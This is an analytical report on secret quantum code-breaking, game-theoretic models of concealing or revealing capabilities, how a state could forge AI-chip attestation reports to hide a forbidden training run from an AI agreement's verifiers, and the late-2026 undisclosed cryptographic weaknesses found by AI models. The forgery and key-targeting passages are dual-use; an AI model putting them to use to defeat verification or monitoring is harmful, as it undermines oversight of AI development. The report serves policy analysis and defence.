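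Ivezic thinks that purchases, hiring and construction will become more informative than scientific papers, because a growing machine needs refrigerators, lasers and factory capacity. Tracking these signs would work best for detecting a superconducting machine with hundreds of refrigerators. An atomic machine would need fewer unusual parts, and a state with a large public programme could say that most of them were for that programme. Better error-correction software would not appear in trade records.

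When quantum researchers stop publishing, the reason is harder to infer now than it was during the Manhattan Project, which Parker uses as a comparison. Companies have been hiring, and researchers who join them often publish less. A stronger sign of a secret program would be several people with complementary skills, such as laser control and error correction, leaving different employers at about the same time for jobs that nobody can identify.

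Some researchers have proposed a ladder of public challenges, with elliptic-curve keys from 6 to 256 bits long, to track quantum computers' progress publicly. Babbush and colleagues doubt that it would give reliable warning. Their circuits need about 4.5 logical qubits per bit of the key, or around 144 for a 32-bit key and 1,150 for a 256-bit key. A team that solved the problems of building larger machines before breaking the 32-bit key might soon reach 256 bits. Babbush and colleagues would treat a public break of a 32-bit key as a possible sign that the move to post-quantum cryptography had already failed. Aaronson makes a similar point, comparing the demand for small factoring results to asking the Manhattan Project in 1943 for a small nuclear explosion.

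A state hiding a cryptographically relevant quantum computer would not enter the key-breaking challenges. The challenges are more useful for testing people who claim a secret breakthrough, since anyone who can break a key can prove it without revealing the method.

Babbush and colleagues think people might discover the first cryptographically relevant quantum computer (CRQC) when someone uses it to take old cryptocurrency, before anyone announces the machine. About 1.7 million bitcoins, nearly 9% of the total, are in an early type of account that displays its public key to everyone. Many of these coins have not moved for years, often because the owners lost their private keys. Anyone with a CRQC could compute those keys and take the coins. Even a slow machine would be enough, because the public keys stay exposed.

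A sudden movement of many old coins with unrelated owners would be strong evidence that someone could compute private keys, though perhaps by a method that needs no quantum computer. If only a few moved, the original owners might have come back. A patient state would leave the coins alone, because a theft would alert every other target. Nobody has emptied these accounts, which is therefore some evidence that thieves do not have a CRQC, but little evidence that intelligence agencies lack one.

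### Migration deadlines and the NSA's 2015 announcement

Governments' schedules for replacing their own cryptography also reveal something about how they assess the quantum threat. In 2022 the White House set a goal of reducing most of the quantum risk to government systems by 2035. Long and colleagues cite later federal guidance that calls for new signatures in sensitive systems by 2031. Google set its own deadline of 2029. Ivezic suggests that such dates hint at assessments officials cannot publish, and his main example is the NSA in 2015.

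The NSA had spent years encouraging government suppliers to adopt elliptic curves. In August 2015 it announced that it would move to quantum-resistant algorithms "in the not too distant future", and advised organisations that had not yet adopted elliptic curves not to spend much money on the switch. No post-quantum standards existed yet. Cryptographers wondered whether the agency had found a way to break elliptic curves, knew of a secret quantum computer or wanted to start a slow transition early.

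More than 11 years later, outsiders still can't be sure which explanation was right, but the agency's other actions best fit the more mundane one. It kept approving 384-bit elliptic curves for top-secret information, which would have been reckless if it believed a rival could already break them. In 2021 it said it did not know when, or even if, anyone would build a CRQC.

A relying state that took the 2015 announcement as advice to begin replacing its cryptography would have been well prepared, though it would probably have been wrong to infer that a working machine existed. Later deadlines are just as ambiguous, because a government has reason to hurry both if it fears a foreign machine and if it has its own and expects others to follow. An unrelated weakness can also prompt a government to hurry, as in December 2026, when the NSA urged faster migration after AI companies reported their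 undisclosed discoveries.

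## Models of hiding, using and revealing a capability

A state that had secretly built a CRQC would have to decide how to use it and whether to tell anyone. Political scientists have studied similar decisions about other secret capabilities, sometimes with simple mathematical models.

### When states reveal a secret capability

Some military capabilities, unlike tanks, may stop working once the enemy learns of them. For example, an enemy that discovers a software flaw used to disable its missiles may repair it. Green and Long (2020), in *Conceal or Reveal?*, call these clandestine capabilities. Hiding one has a political disadvantage, because it cannot deter a rival that does not know about it. Green and Long argue that revealing one can benefit a state during a long peacetime rivalry, whereas most earlier scholars thought states had little reason to do so. The benefit depends on whether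 the state has other ways to do the same job and whether the rival could respond effectively.

In International Security's 2021 podcast episode *Concealing and Revealing Clandestine Military Capabilities*, Austin Long explained how states decide whether to hide, use or reveal a capability. In a major war, a state will use what it has. In a crisis, it might reveal a capability to make its rival back down, but the rival could then repair the weakness it exploits and reopen the dispute two years later. In peacetime, a well-chosen revelation can change what the rival decides to build.

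The main case is the American effort to track Soviet missile submarines. In the 1960s the US kept this capability secret because it had no other source of such good warning of a major war, and because it expected the Soviets to fix the weakness easily if they learned of it. John Walker, a spy in the US Navy, revealed it to the Soviets, who then built missiles with a much longer range and kept their submarines close to home. By the 1980s the US had regained some of its tracking ability and believed the Soviets would struggle to build quieter submarines even if they knew about it. Navy leaders began to discuss it openly, including before Congress. The case covers one technology in one country, so it is better evidence of how officials reason than of how often states reveal their secrets.

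*Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long, 2017) gives an example that is closer to code-breaking. In 1983 the Soviet Union shot down a Korean airliner and lied about how it happened. The Reagan administration exposed the lie by revealing that it had intercepted Soviet air defence communications. The likely loss of intelligence was limited because the US had other sources and the Soviet air defence forces were likely to resist an expensive change to their procedures and encryption.

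A CRQC that reads current messages is much closer to the kind of capability that Long expects states to hide most deeply. Spies and software flaws could replace only part of what it provides, and its targets, if they learned of it, could switch to post-quantum cryptography, which is already public. No upgrade, however, can protect messages that have already been recorded.

A forgery works only if the verifier believes it, and the verifier could stop believing reports from chips on the day it learned of the quantum computer. Revealing the computer could therefore make forgery useless, even where the chips have elliptic-curve keys burned into them and would take years to replace.

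Green and Long also discuss deception as a way round the trade-off. In the 1980s the US apparently let the Soviets learn that its stealth technology worked while misleading them about how it worked. In 1988 the CIA had no evidence of a Soviet countermeasure. Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, suggests that a state can show what a weapon does and keep the technical details secret. Keeping those details secret would not help the holder of a CRQC much, because a target can adopt post-quantum cryptography without knowing anything about the machine's design.

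### What a forgery would have to be worth

Forging evidence risks exposing the machine, which would immediately end the holder's secret reading of a rival's messages. Suppose, using invented numbers, that this reading is worth 1 unit a month and would otherwise last another 60 months. If a particular forgery has a 10% chance of exposing the machine, the holder loses 0.1 × 60 = 6 units on average. The forgery is worthwhile only if it gains the holder more than that.

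The 10% is the chance of exposing the quantum computer, which is lower than the chance that someone detects the forgery. For example, it would be 10% if the verifier had a 40% chance of finding the report false and investigators traced one in four such discoveries to a quantum computer rather than a stolen key.

On these numbers, the holder would read messages routinely and save forgery for rare, high-stakes cases, such as hiding a training run that might give it a decisive lead. The table shows how much the forgery would have to be worth under other assumptions.

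| Months of reading left | 2% chance of exposure | 10% chance | 30% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 1.2 units | 6 units | 18 units |
| 24 | 0.5 units | 2.4 units | 7.2 units |
| 6 | 0.1 units | 0.6 units | 1.8 units |

With attestation, forgery puts more of the capability's value at risk than these figures suggest, because a prover that starts forging reports usually has to continue. Suppose the forged reports carry a 2% chance of exposure each month. The holder would then have only about a 30% chance of keeping its secret for five years, and could expect about 35 months of reading instead of 60. To offset this loss, the forgeries would have to be worth about 0.7 units a month, not much less than the reading itself.

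As a migration deadline approaches, the holder would switch from preferring to read messages to preferring to forge signatures. If the rival will finish protecting its messages in six months, the holder has little intelligence left to lose, and the one-off forgery needs to be worth only 0.6 units. A verification regime may therefore be most at risk when governments have moved their own communications to post-quantum cryptography but their rivals' chips still sign with elliptic curves.

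The holder also has less to lose from forgery if it expects a spy to reveal its capability soon, or if most of the capability's value comes from old recordings, which it could still read after exposure. Fear of sanctions or retaliation would make it more reluctant to forge.

### Waiting for high stakes

Axelrod and Iliev (2014), in *Timing of cyber conflict*, give a more general model of when to use a secret weakness in a rival's computers. They define stealth, *S*, as the chance that the weakness will still be usable next year if the attacker uses it now, and persistence, *P*, as the chance if the attacker does not. The stakes, *s*, vary from year to year, and the attacker acts only when they reach a threshold *T*. The value of the weakness is then

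*V* = Pr(*s* ≥ *T*) × (*G* + *wSV*) + Pr(*s* < *T*) × *wPV*,

where *G* is the average gain when the attacker acts and *w* is a discount for delay, which they set at 0.9.

In their example, a die roll sets the stakes each year. With a persistence of 80% and a stealth of 10%, the attacker does best to wait for a 3 or higher. At the same persistence, it should act every year if stealth is 70% or more. Higher persistence favours waiting. If stealth is half of persistence, an attacker should use a weakness immediately when it has only a 10% chance of lasting unused, but wait for a 4 or higher when it is certain to last. Stakes that are usually small but occasionally enormous also favour waiting. With a persistence of 80% and a stealth of 40%, changing the six outcomes from 1 to 6 to 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 raises the best threshold from the third outcome to the fourth.

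Reading with a CRQC has high stealth and forging has lower, so the model supports the same pattern as the simpler calculation. The model does not cover a single machine with two uses where one use endangers the other.

Axelrod and Iliev's historical cases are a weak test of their model, because the two researchers estimated stealth and persistence after seeing what happened. They think Stuxnet, the worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges, was used early because it depended on four unpublished software flaws that someone might soon have repaired. They think China acted too early in 2010, when it cut off exports of rare-earth materials to Japan after Japan detained a trawler captain. Japan released him within three days, but importing countries then invested in other suppliers, and China could not use the same threat again.

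Their warning to defenders, that an attacker may be saving its best methods for a more important occasion, applies to attestation. Years without a known forgery are therefore poor evidence that no rival can forge attestations.

*The Rational Timing of Surprise* (Axelrod, 1979), which presents an earlier version of the model, lists cracked codes among the resources a state might save in this way. Axelrod notes that negotiators can sometimes divide a treaty into stages so that the stakes never rise high enough to justify a surprise. For example, a forger would gain less from any one false report if an AI agreement released chips in small batches rather than all at once.

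### Why a listener might stay quiet

The 60-month calculation assumes that reading carries no risk, but a state usually has to act on what it reads to gain much from it. *Intelligence Breakthroughs* (Bils, Judd and Smith, 2024) centers on the risk that acting will reveal the capability. In its model, a target does not know whether a spy can listen. In each period, the target learns which of two situations it is in and sends a true or false message about it. A listening spy sees the message and chooses how boldly to act on it. A spy that cannot listen always takes the cautious middle course, so any bold action reveals to the target that the spy is listening.

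The target's behaviour depends on how strongly it suspects a listener and on how much it loses by sending its own side false messages, *c*. If *c* is 0.2, a target that puts the chance of a listener at 20% or less always sends true messages, and a listener then always acts on them. A more suspicious target sometimes lies. If its suspicion starts at 50%, one period in which no listener acts reduces it to less than 38%, a second to less than 22% and a third to less than 3%. A listener may therefore do well to wait until the target is less suspicious. Once the listener acts, the target knows it has a listener and sends true messages only 60% of the time.

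The target in the model cannot change its cipher. The target of a CRQC would change its cipher, so a real listener would have more reason to wait. The model also leaves out cover sources, which let Britain act on Enigma decrypts without revealing them. But it suggests amending the earlier result to say that the holder of a CRQC would read messages constantly and act on them much less often.

### How suspicion weakens a clean report

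A relying state does not know whether its rival has a CRQC, so it has less reason to trust any report, honest or forged. Suppose, again for illustration, that 10% of provers cheat, that honest provers always produce clean reports, and that 2% of cheaters pass the check without forging anything. Out of 1,000 provers, 900 honest ones and 2 cheaters would pass, so the chance that a prover with a clean report is cheating is 2 in 902, or about 0.2%.

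Suppose there is a chance *f* that the prover can forge at will. A cheater then passes with probability *m* = *f* + 0.02(1 − *f*), and by Bayes' rule the chance that a prover with a clean report has cheated is 0.1*m*/(0.1*m* + 0.9).

| Chance that the prover can forge | Chance of cheating after a clean report |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.2% |
| 5% | 0.8% |
| 10% | 1.3% |
| 50% | 5.4% |
| 100% | 10% |

A clean report is still good evidence if there is a 5% chance that the prover can forge it. At 50%, it only roughly halves the verifier's original suspicion, and at 100% it provides no evidence.

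These figures rest on the optimistic assumption that a state able to forge is no more likely to cheat than any other. If half of the states with a CRQC would cheat, compared with 10% of the rest, and there is a 5% chance that the prover has one, the chance that it is cheating after a clean report would be 3%.

Collecting more clean reports cannot rule out a cheater who can forge them. If cheaters without a CRQC had an independent 98% chance of failing each check, a few clean reports would nearly rule them out, but a forger would pass every time. With a 5% chance that the prover can forge, the chance of cheating never falls below about 0.55%, however many clean reports arrive.

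*Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) analyses the general effect of a small chance that a whole method of gathering evidence has failed. In one example, several witnesses separately pick the same suspect from a police line-up. If there is a 1% chance that the line-up is biased, so that witnesses usually pick the suspect whether or not he is guilty, no number of unanimous witnesses can make his guilt 95% certain. Past some point, further agreement makes guilt less likely, because real witnesses make mistakes and perfect agreement suggests a biased line-up.

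Attestation could show the same effect if honest reports sometimes fail by accident. Suppose 1% of them do, and a careless forger never includes a failure. If 10% of provers cheat, as before, and there is a 5% chance that the prover can forge reports, the probability that the prover is cheating is about 1.5% after 100 perfect reports and 10% after 300. A careful forger would include some failures, so this check would catch only careless forgers.

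### When the accused calls genuine evidence forged

Doubt about signatures can also protect a state that has cheated. Suppose A publishes a signed report showing forbidden firmware on one of B's chips. The report is genuine, but B says A forged it, and other states have to decide whom to believe.

Suppose they put the chance of a violation at 10% beforehand and think a real violation would produce such a report half the time. If nobody can forge signatures, the report proves the violation. Now suppose they think there is a 5% chance that A can forge signatures, and a 20% chance that A would frame an innocent B if it could. An innocent B then faces a 1% chance of a false report, and the chance that B is guilty after a report is about 85%. If the chance that A can forge signatures is 50% instead, the chance that B is guilty falls to 36%.

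A small suspicion of forgery can therefore weaken an accusation more than it weakens a clean report. The 5% chance of forgery raised the risk of a violation after a clean report by only about half a percentage point, but it lowered confidence in a reported violation enough that hesitant allies might not agree to sanctions. The damage is greater when violations are rare. If the prior chance of a violation were only 1%, the same report of a violation would leave only a 34% chance that B was guilty.

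B risks little with its denial if it has no quantum computer. If it has one, claiming that someone has broken the signatures is riskier, because that would encourage A to replace its encryption as well. B might then prefer to blame a stolen key.

### Monitoring that reveals too much

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, explain why states seldom agree to limit their weapons, even though arming is expensive for everyone. Monitoring must reveal enough to catch cheating, but not so much that the monitoring state could exploit the information in a war or an arms race. States will not reach an agreement if no level of monitoring meets both requirements.

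The main historical examples offered for this account support it fairly well. Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships, which took years to build in open shipyards where spies could see them. They did not limit armies or air forces, which would have required inspections. Britain opposed these partly because they would have revealed how low its military stocks were. Iraq obstructed weapons inspectors in the 1990s even after it had ended its programmes, because Saddam Hussein feared that the US would use the inspections to help overthrow him. He had reason to, since the CIA had agents in the inspection teams. In the 1980s, American and Soviet negotiators solved a similar problem with a sensor at a missile factory that detected banned missiles without revealing the details of permitted ones.

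In the mathematical model, A monitors B, and B can try to arm secretly. Leaving out the discount for delay, B complies if

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × *S* ≥ λ*G* − *k*.

Here λ is the chance that an attempt to arm succeeds in a given period, τ is the chance that A detects a failed attempt, *S* is the most that A can offer for compliance, *G* is what B gains from success compared with being caught, and *k* is the cost of trying. With illustrative values of λ = 0.1, *S* = 2, *G* = 12 and *k* = 0.2, A must detect at least 44% of failed attempts for B to comply.

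Suppose attestation and other checks would normally give A an 80% chance of detecting cheating by B. If B has a CRQC and can forge its reports, that chance might be only 30%. B would then find cheating worthwhile, while A kept rewarding it for apparent compliance.

If A has the CRQC, secretly reading B's messages would help A discover cheating but not deter it. Coe and Vaynman include eavesdropping among the ways a state can monitor a rival without its cooperation. Suppose A might detect 80% of violations this way, with no inspections, but B thinks the chance of detection is 30%. B decides whether to cheat based on the chance it expects, so it will cheat, and A will probably catch it and then struggle to prove the violation without revealing its source. If A announces that it can read B's messages, B will change its encryption and the chance of detection will fall back to 30%.

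Satellites worked better in the Cold War because both sides knew about them and could not easily hide missile silos from them. Coe and Vaynman's model assumes that both states know the chance of detection, so it does not cover a secret CRQC. The results for both cases here extend their argument.

A secret CRQC could also make monitoring more dangerous for B than B realises, because A could read B's data on its way to an inspectorate that B trusts. Coe and Vaynman list neutral monitors as a possible solution to their trade-off, but warn that a rival might penetrate them. A CRQC would make such penetration easier.

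If B merely suspects that A can read its messages, it may refuse all electronic monitoring, as Iraq refused some inspections. An article in the online security magazine War on the Rocks applied Coe and Vaynman's trade-off to AI and suggested that AI may be harder to restrain than nuclear weapons. Some nuclear agreements rested partly on both sides accepting parity, whereas a state that won an AI race might keep its lead indefinitely.

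Models like these cannot show how likely a state is to have a CRQC or to risk using it for forgery. Nobody outside a holder's government could estimate the 10% chance of exposure or the monthly value of reading, and even its own officials might be badly wrong. Results about the direction of an effect deserve more confidence. For example, forgery becomes more attractive as the time left for reading shrinks, and doubt about signatures limits what repeated reports can prove.

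### Disclosing a weakness or keeping it

An equities decision is a government's choice between disclosing a weakness so that it is fixed and keeping it secret for intelligence use. When a government discloses an ordinary software flaw, the software's maker learns something new. It is already public knowledge that a large quantum computer would break RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, so a government that had one would be disclosing only that it exists.

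The argument for disclosing a cryptographically relevant quantum computer (CRQC) is that a rival might have one too. Suppose reading encrypted messages is worth 1 unit a month to the holder's government, and a rival's CRQC would do 5 units of damage a month to the holder's own companies and citizens. If disclosure would stop both the reading and the damage, it is worthwhile when the chance that a rival has a CRQC exceeds 20%.

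Axelrod and Iliev cite a study of browser flaws in which other people independently rediscovered only 3 to 5% of them over three years. This low rate strengthens the case for keeping a software flaw secret. The case may be weaker for a CRQC, because several quantum companies are at similar stages and its holder could expect a rival to catch up much sooner. But a government can quietly protect its most important networks first, and its officials may then worry less about the damage others could suffer from its secrecy.

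The models treat a state as a single decision-maker, but the choice may fall to a few officials who know only part of the problem. Green and Long found in 2017 that the US divided control of its most secret programmes between the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies, and that the very few people who saw both sides were usually senior and very busy. They proposed a single committee with its own full-time staff. Without a similar body, an agency might decide to keep reading a rival's messages, unaware that diplomats were about to rely on the same cryptography in an AI agreement. The US government faces a comparable decision about the discoveries that AI companies reported in December 2026.

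### Announcing the machine

Officials sometimes reveal military secrets on purpose. In 2016 Robert Work, then US deputy secretary of defence, summed up his department's policy as "We will reveal for deterrence, and we will conceal for war-fighting advantage". Mahnken's *Selective Disclosure* describes ways to do this, drawing on the B-1 bomber, two stealth aircraft and a series of missile defence experiments.

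A holder could easily prove that it had a CRQC, for example by signing a message with a well-known company's private key. Announcing the capability would display the holder's technical strength and might persuade rivals that they could not keep secrets from it. The announcement would also push the holder's own companies and allies to replace their cryptography.

A state that announced its code-breaking capability would lose much of its access to new messages as its targets replaced their encryption. Verifiers would stop accepting signatures it could forge, and other states would doubt any evidence of cheating it presented. The announcement would also encourage rivals by proving that a working machine is possible, and Google's partly secret circuits showed how much such proof can help. Allison, Herzog and colleagues (2020) discuss this risk of spreading technology in *Correspondence*, an exchange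 about Green and Long's argument.

Whether to reveal the machine depends on what the holder wants it for. A prover that planned to forge reports would have nothing to gain from an announcement, since its forgeries would stop working. A state that mostly read messages would usually prefer silence too. The case for disclosure is strongest for a state that has already protected its own systems and expects rivals to finish their machines soon, because it has little time left to read messages in secret. Even that state could urge everyone to migrate faster without admitting that it has a machine.

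A state that wanted only to weaken trust in attestation might not need a quantum computer. Hinting that it had one could be enough to make its rivals doubt attestations. The rivals could challenge it to break a test key, but a refusal would prove little, because a state that had the machine might also refuse.

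## The undisclosed cryptographic weaknesses of late 2026

In December 2026 the US government announced that it knew of weaknesses in cryptography that other countries also use, but it did not identify the weaknesses. Other governments are now in something like the position of a relying state. AI models found the weaknesses, which are mathematical, and neither the government nor the companies involved have reported any advance in quantum hardware, so the case is not evidence that anyone has a secret quantum computer.

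### Rumours and the lattice papers

In the second half of November, rumours spread that an AI model had secretly broken widely used encryption. *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026) reports that some people on social media falsely claimed that RSA had been broken. On 28 November the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase wrote that it knew of no specific sign of a practical threat.

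That weekend Steve Weis, an engineer at Anthropic, announced the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), whose 21 members come from universities, research institutes and companies. The group reviews new attacks and advises on how to disclose them. Weis said the group was independent of Anthropic (Otto, 2026, *Cryptographers form review group in the midst of rumors over encryption discoveries*).

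Anthropic published four papers on 30 November about lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. The two main US post-quantum standards, ML-KEM for key exchange and ML-DSA for signatures, depend on the difficulty of finding particular points in these grids. One paper presents a new quantum attack on the structured lattices these standards use. The other three support the security of lattice cryptography.

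For a fixed number of structured blocks, the attack's running time grows roughly as *n* to the power log *n*, where *n* is the block size. That is much slower than exponential growth, so the attack would become important if the blocks were very large. But the standards keep *n* at 256 and gain strength by adding blocks. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) estimates that attacking even the weakest versions would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations, many more than older attacks need. The group advised everyone to keep moving to the new standards, because a quantum computer could break RSA and elliptic curves with far less work.

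On 2 December the NSA announced discoveries affecting systems already in use, which showed that the rumours had substance. Until then, the lattice papers had seemed to explain them. Several CIRG members had received the papers' results on 16 November, about when the rumours began, so talk about those results may have started them.

### What the companies have said and withheld

Tsai records that Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle endorsed the government's advice late on 2 December. On 3 December NIST wrote that it had assessed the research Anthropic reported, remained confident in its post-quantum standards, and would soon bring forward the dates for retiring the current standards. In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, Soghoian (2026) points out that NIST named no algorithms and seemed to be discussing only the lattice papers.

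Most of what is known comes from a joint statement with OpenAI that Anthropic (2026) published on 5 December. Researchers at the two companies separately found weaknesses "in recent months" while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses have always existed, do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards and are unrelated to the lattice papers. Both companies reported them promptly to the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when.

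The companies did not name the affected algorithms, and they are keeping their methods and the exact dates of discovery secret. They also did not say whether an attack would need a quantum computer, or whether they had both found the same weakness. *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026) is the newest report, dated 6 December, and adds no technical details.

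### How outsiders inferred the likely target

In its guidance, the NSA tells operators to record the cryptography they use and to look for certain types, including a signature scheme called EdDSA and elliptic curves other than P-384 and the larger P-521. The list therefore covers P-256, NIST's 256-bit curve, and Curve25519, which is about the same size. These two curves secure most internet connections that lack post-quantum protection. RSA is not on the list. The NSA accepts P-384 or 3,072-bit RSA for new root keys, and it allows 2,048-bit RSA in some older systems.

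Valsorda (2026), who maintains the cryptographic software for the Go programming language, concluded from this in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* that 256-bit curves are probably broken or much weaker than thought. He also thinks the attack runs on ordinary computers. A new quantum algorithm would pose little threat without progress towards a cryptographically relevant quantum computer (CRQC), and the NSA mentions no such progress.

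int08h's *Yes, P-256 is probably cooked* (2026) relays an objection from the cryptographer Nadim Kobeissi. The NSA dropped P-256 from its approved list a decade ago, so its absence now is weak evidence of a new attack. But 2,048-bit RSA is not on the approved list either, and the NSA tolerates it. That is odd, because the usual estimates make P-256 the stronger of the two. They put the work of breaking P-256 at about 2¹²⁸ steps, or 128 "bits of security", and that of breaking 2,048-bit RSA at about 2¹¹². Garrett (2026), in *What do we do with keys?*, offers an innocent explanation, which is that some old equipment can use only 2,048-bit RSA.

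Browser makers' decisions are stronger evidence of a weakness. From 15 March 2027, Google's Chrome will stop trusting certificate authorities that use P-256 keys but will still trust those that use 2,048-bit RSA. Garrett infers that Chrome's developers have reason to think P-256 is now the weaker of the two. Chrome will still accept P-256 keys from individual websites, though it no longer accepts 1,024-bit RSA, which has about 80 bits of security. Garrett suggests that P-256 may therefore still have at least that much security, but this inference is weak, because so many websites use P-256 that Chrome could hardly reject them all at once.

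Soghoian also reports that Bruce Schneier, a well-known security expert, heard from a reliable source that P-256 "was broken". Schneier cautioned that cryptographers use the word differently from other people. They may call a scheme broken as soon as an attack beats its intended strength, even if the attack is impractical. By 5 December the rumours were specific enough that Cook (2026) asked, in *Cryptography rumors are getting more specific*, how strong 256-bit curves would be if the rumours were true.

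A faster attack than any published could break P-256 but not P-384. The best published attack on a curve with 2ⁿ points takes about 2ⁿᐟ² steps, which is 2¹²⁸ for P-256 and 2¹⁹² for P-384. As an illustration, if a new method took 2ⁿᐟ³ steps, breaking P-256 would take about 2⁸⁵, perhaps within reach of a rich state, while breaking P-384 would still take 2¹²⁸. Such a method would fit the NSA's list and Chrome's decision, but so would many other attacks.

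The clues point fairly strongly to 256-bit curves but reveal almost nothing about what an attack would cost. They are also less independent than they look, because most commentators started from the same NSA document.

### Why the official statements seemed to conflict

The NSA described a "significant threat" in its own notice, but said in its joint statement with two other agencies that there was no "immediate and widespread" threat. Some press coverage went further than either document. The headline of Tangermann (2026), *NSA Says AI Labs Have Broken Major Encryption Protocols*, attributed a claim to the agency that it had not made.

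Valsorda thinks the two texts were for different readers and could both be true. The attack might already work but cost so much that only a few organisations could run it, making the threat immediate but not widespread. Rob Joyce, formerly of the NSA, said people were reading too much into the advice, which he considered a strategic priority and not an emergency. According to Shostack (2026), in *Pointers to cryptographic analysis*, Cloudflare's Matthew Prince had told people to assume that RSA was affected too, but later told them only to follow the NSA's guidelines.

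The NSA had a separate reason to hurry. A deadline under its newer list of approved algorithms falls on 1 January 2027 (Otto, 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*).

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) gave a similar mixture of warning and reassurance on 3 December. Its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, said there was no immediate threat and that people need not worry about their bank accounts. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that he did not expect criminals to be able to exploit the discovery, which would remain "the domain of national security". That should reassure a bank's customers much more than a relying state, because the forgers who might target it are other states.

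Bitcoin, whose accounts use a 256-bit curve, fell to a two-year low on the same day, as one would expect if traders believed Valsorda. The traders had probably read the same public posts as everyone else, so the price is poor evidence that any of them knew more.

### Whether the NSA already knew

Wang (2026), in *Did AI rediscover a cryptographic attack NSA had known since 2015?*, suspects that the NSA has known for more than a decade how to attack 256-bit curves at great expense. On this theory, the agency is issuing a warning now because AI models have found the attack, so the agency can no longer keep it secret. If so, the US would have been in much the same position as the holder of a CRQC, at least for reading messages.

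Wang's main evidence is the NSA's 2015 list of approved algorithms, which required elliptic curves to have 192 bits of security but accepted RSA with 128. Wang also asks how the agency could be confident that P-384 is still safe if it had learned of the attack only recently.

Neither point is strong. The NSA said at the time that it had restored RSA because older systems would stay in use longer than it had planned. And a few weeks of analysis might be enough to show that an attack becomes much harder on longer keys. In the illustration above, P-384 would take about 2⁴³ times as much work as P-256. Whitehouse called the discovery "new", which counts against the theory a little, though British officials might not know what the NSA had kept secret, or might not be free to say.

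Soghoian thinks only people with access to classified information can settle the question. The dates the companies are withholding would help. The NSA announced other post-quantum measures on 1 October, according to its *News & Highlights*, and outsiders cannot tell whether it had heard from the companies by then.

### Which other governments know

At least one ally knew of the discovery before the public did. Whitehouse said the NCSC had learned of it from its US partner through classified channels. He confirmed that it affects algorithms in current use but would not identify them or say whether the threat involves quantum computers, and he referred questions about the secrecy to the NSA. The prime minister's office also backed the American assessment, according to The News International's *Britain says AI advances pose encryption threat* (2026).

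The public does not know whether Britain received the method or only a summary, or whether the US told any other ally. Cloudflare, a private company, may know more than most governments about which signatures are safe.

The Chinese government seems not to have publicly responded to the December announcements by 6 December. Martin's *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (2026) reported that in September Chen Yixin, the head of China's Ministry of State Security, named models from Anthropic and OpenAI as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in cyber capabilities. In November a foreign ministry spokesperson called for new international rules on AI and cybersecurity under the United Nations, according to Global Times' *China expresses ‘serious concern’ over UK's unfounded ‘cyber challenge’ claims* (2026). Both officials were talking about AI-assisted hacking in general.

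Chinese researchers are also using AI to attack cryptography. China is choosing its own new cryptographic standards, and in September it published 119 proposals for testing. Researchers at a Finnish and a Chinese university credited Chinese models with helping to find 63 weaknesses in the proposals, 25 of them critical, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI models help find encryption flaws as global security fears mount* (2026). A model from the start-up Z.AI helped find 56 of the 63. This does not show that a Chinese laboratory could repeat the American discovery, because new, lightly tested proposals are much easier targets than curves that cryptographers have studied for decades. If a Chinese laboratory had already repeated it, the Chinese government would have little reason to announce it.

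### What a relying state can conclude about chip signatures

Under the most common interpretation, the discoveries have not weakened the signatures on today's leading AI chips. The table shows this for the key types that matter most to attestation and to the messages around it. Its last column is inference, since no official has named a broken algorithm.

| Key | Where it matters | NSA guidance, December 2026 | Probable state |
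|---|---|---|---|
| P-384 | NVIDIA and AMD chip identities | Acceptable as a stopgap | Not known to be weakened |
| 4,096-bit RSA | AMD's root and intermediate keys | Above the minimum size for a stopgap | Not known to be weakened |
| 2,048-bit RSA | Older security chips in computers | Some older systems only | Not known to be weakened |
| P-256 | Older security chips, many internet connections | Find and replace | Probably weakened, by an unknown amount |
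| Curve25519 | Many internet connections | Find and replace | Possibly weakened |

P-384 deserves less confidence than it did in October. It relies on the same kind of mathematics as P-256, and Valsorda recommends it only as a stopgap because attacks tend to improve. The NSA also warns that some protections stay in equipment for its whole working life and may be expensive to replace (Sabin, 2026, *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings*). This is true of the keys burned into AI chips.

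The computers that host the AI chips may already be a weak point. Many have a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a small security chip that holds the computer's identity key. Garrett says most TPMs more than a couple of years old support only 2,048-bit RSA and P-256. If a regime also relied on signed reports about the host computer's software, those reports might be easier to forge than the GPU's own reports.

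Garrett also argues that a P-256 key in a TPM is still worth having if breaking it by calculation costs more than extracting it physically, which probably costs tens of thousands of dollars at most. This reasoning works for a company worried about thieves, but not for a relying state, because a rival government could spend millions on a single root key and could use calculation to attack chips it has no physical access to.

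Much depends on a question that int08h raises, which is what an attacker needs besides the public key:

- If the attack needs many signatures from one key, attestation supplies them, since a chip signs a new report at every check. The owner of a chip could collect as many as it liked. Root keys sign very little and would be safer.
- If the attack needs one enormous calculation for each curve, after which every key on that curve is cheap, an attacker could compute thousands of chip keys and would have no need to concentrate on the root.
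- If the attack needs only the public key but is expensive each time, the root and intermediate keys are the obvious targets, as they would be for a slow quantum computer.

As with an early quantum computer, reading messages is probably the more immediate danger, because a weakness confined to 256-bit curves would not affect P-384 chip signatures.

Old records signed with P-256 are in doubt too, because "recent months" applies only to the two companies that have come forward.

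### Arguments for and against withholding the details

Secrecy gives people time to replace weak keys. If the companies published their method now, every government and probably some criminals could use it while P-256 was still in use almost everywhere. Anthropic and OpenAI expect to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027, while the NCSC's target for Britain's highest-priority systems is the end of 2030. The companies are also trying to stop their models from helping anyone else develop such attacks. int08h cites a late-November news report that OpenAI's chief research officer told staff to stop using the company's AI on mathematical problems whose solutions might break cryptography.

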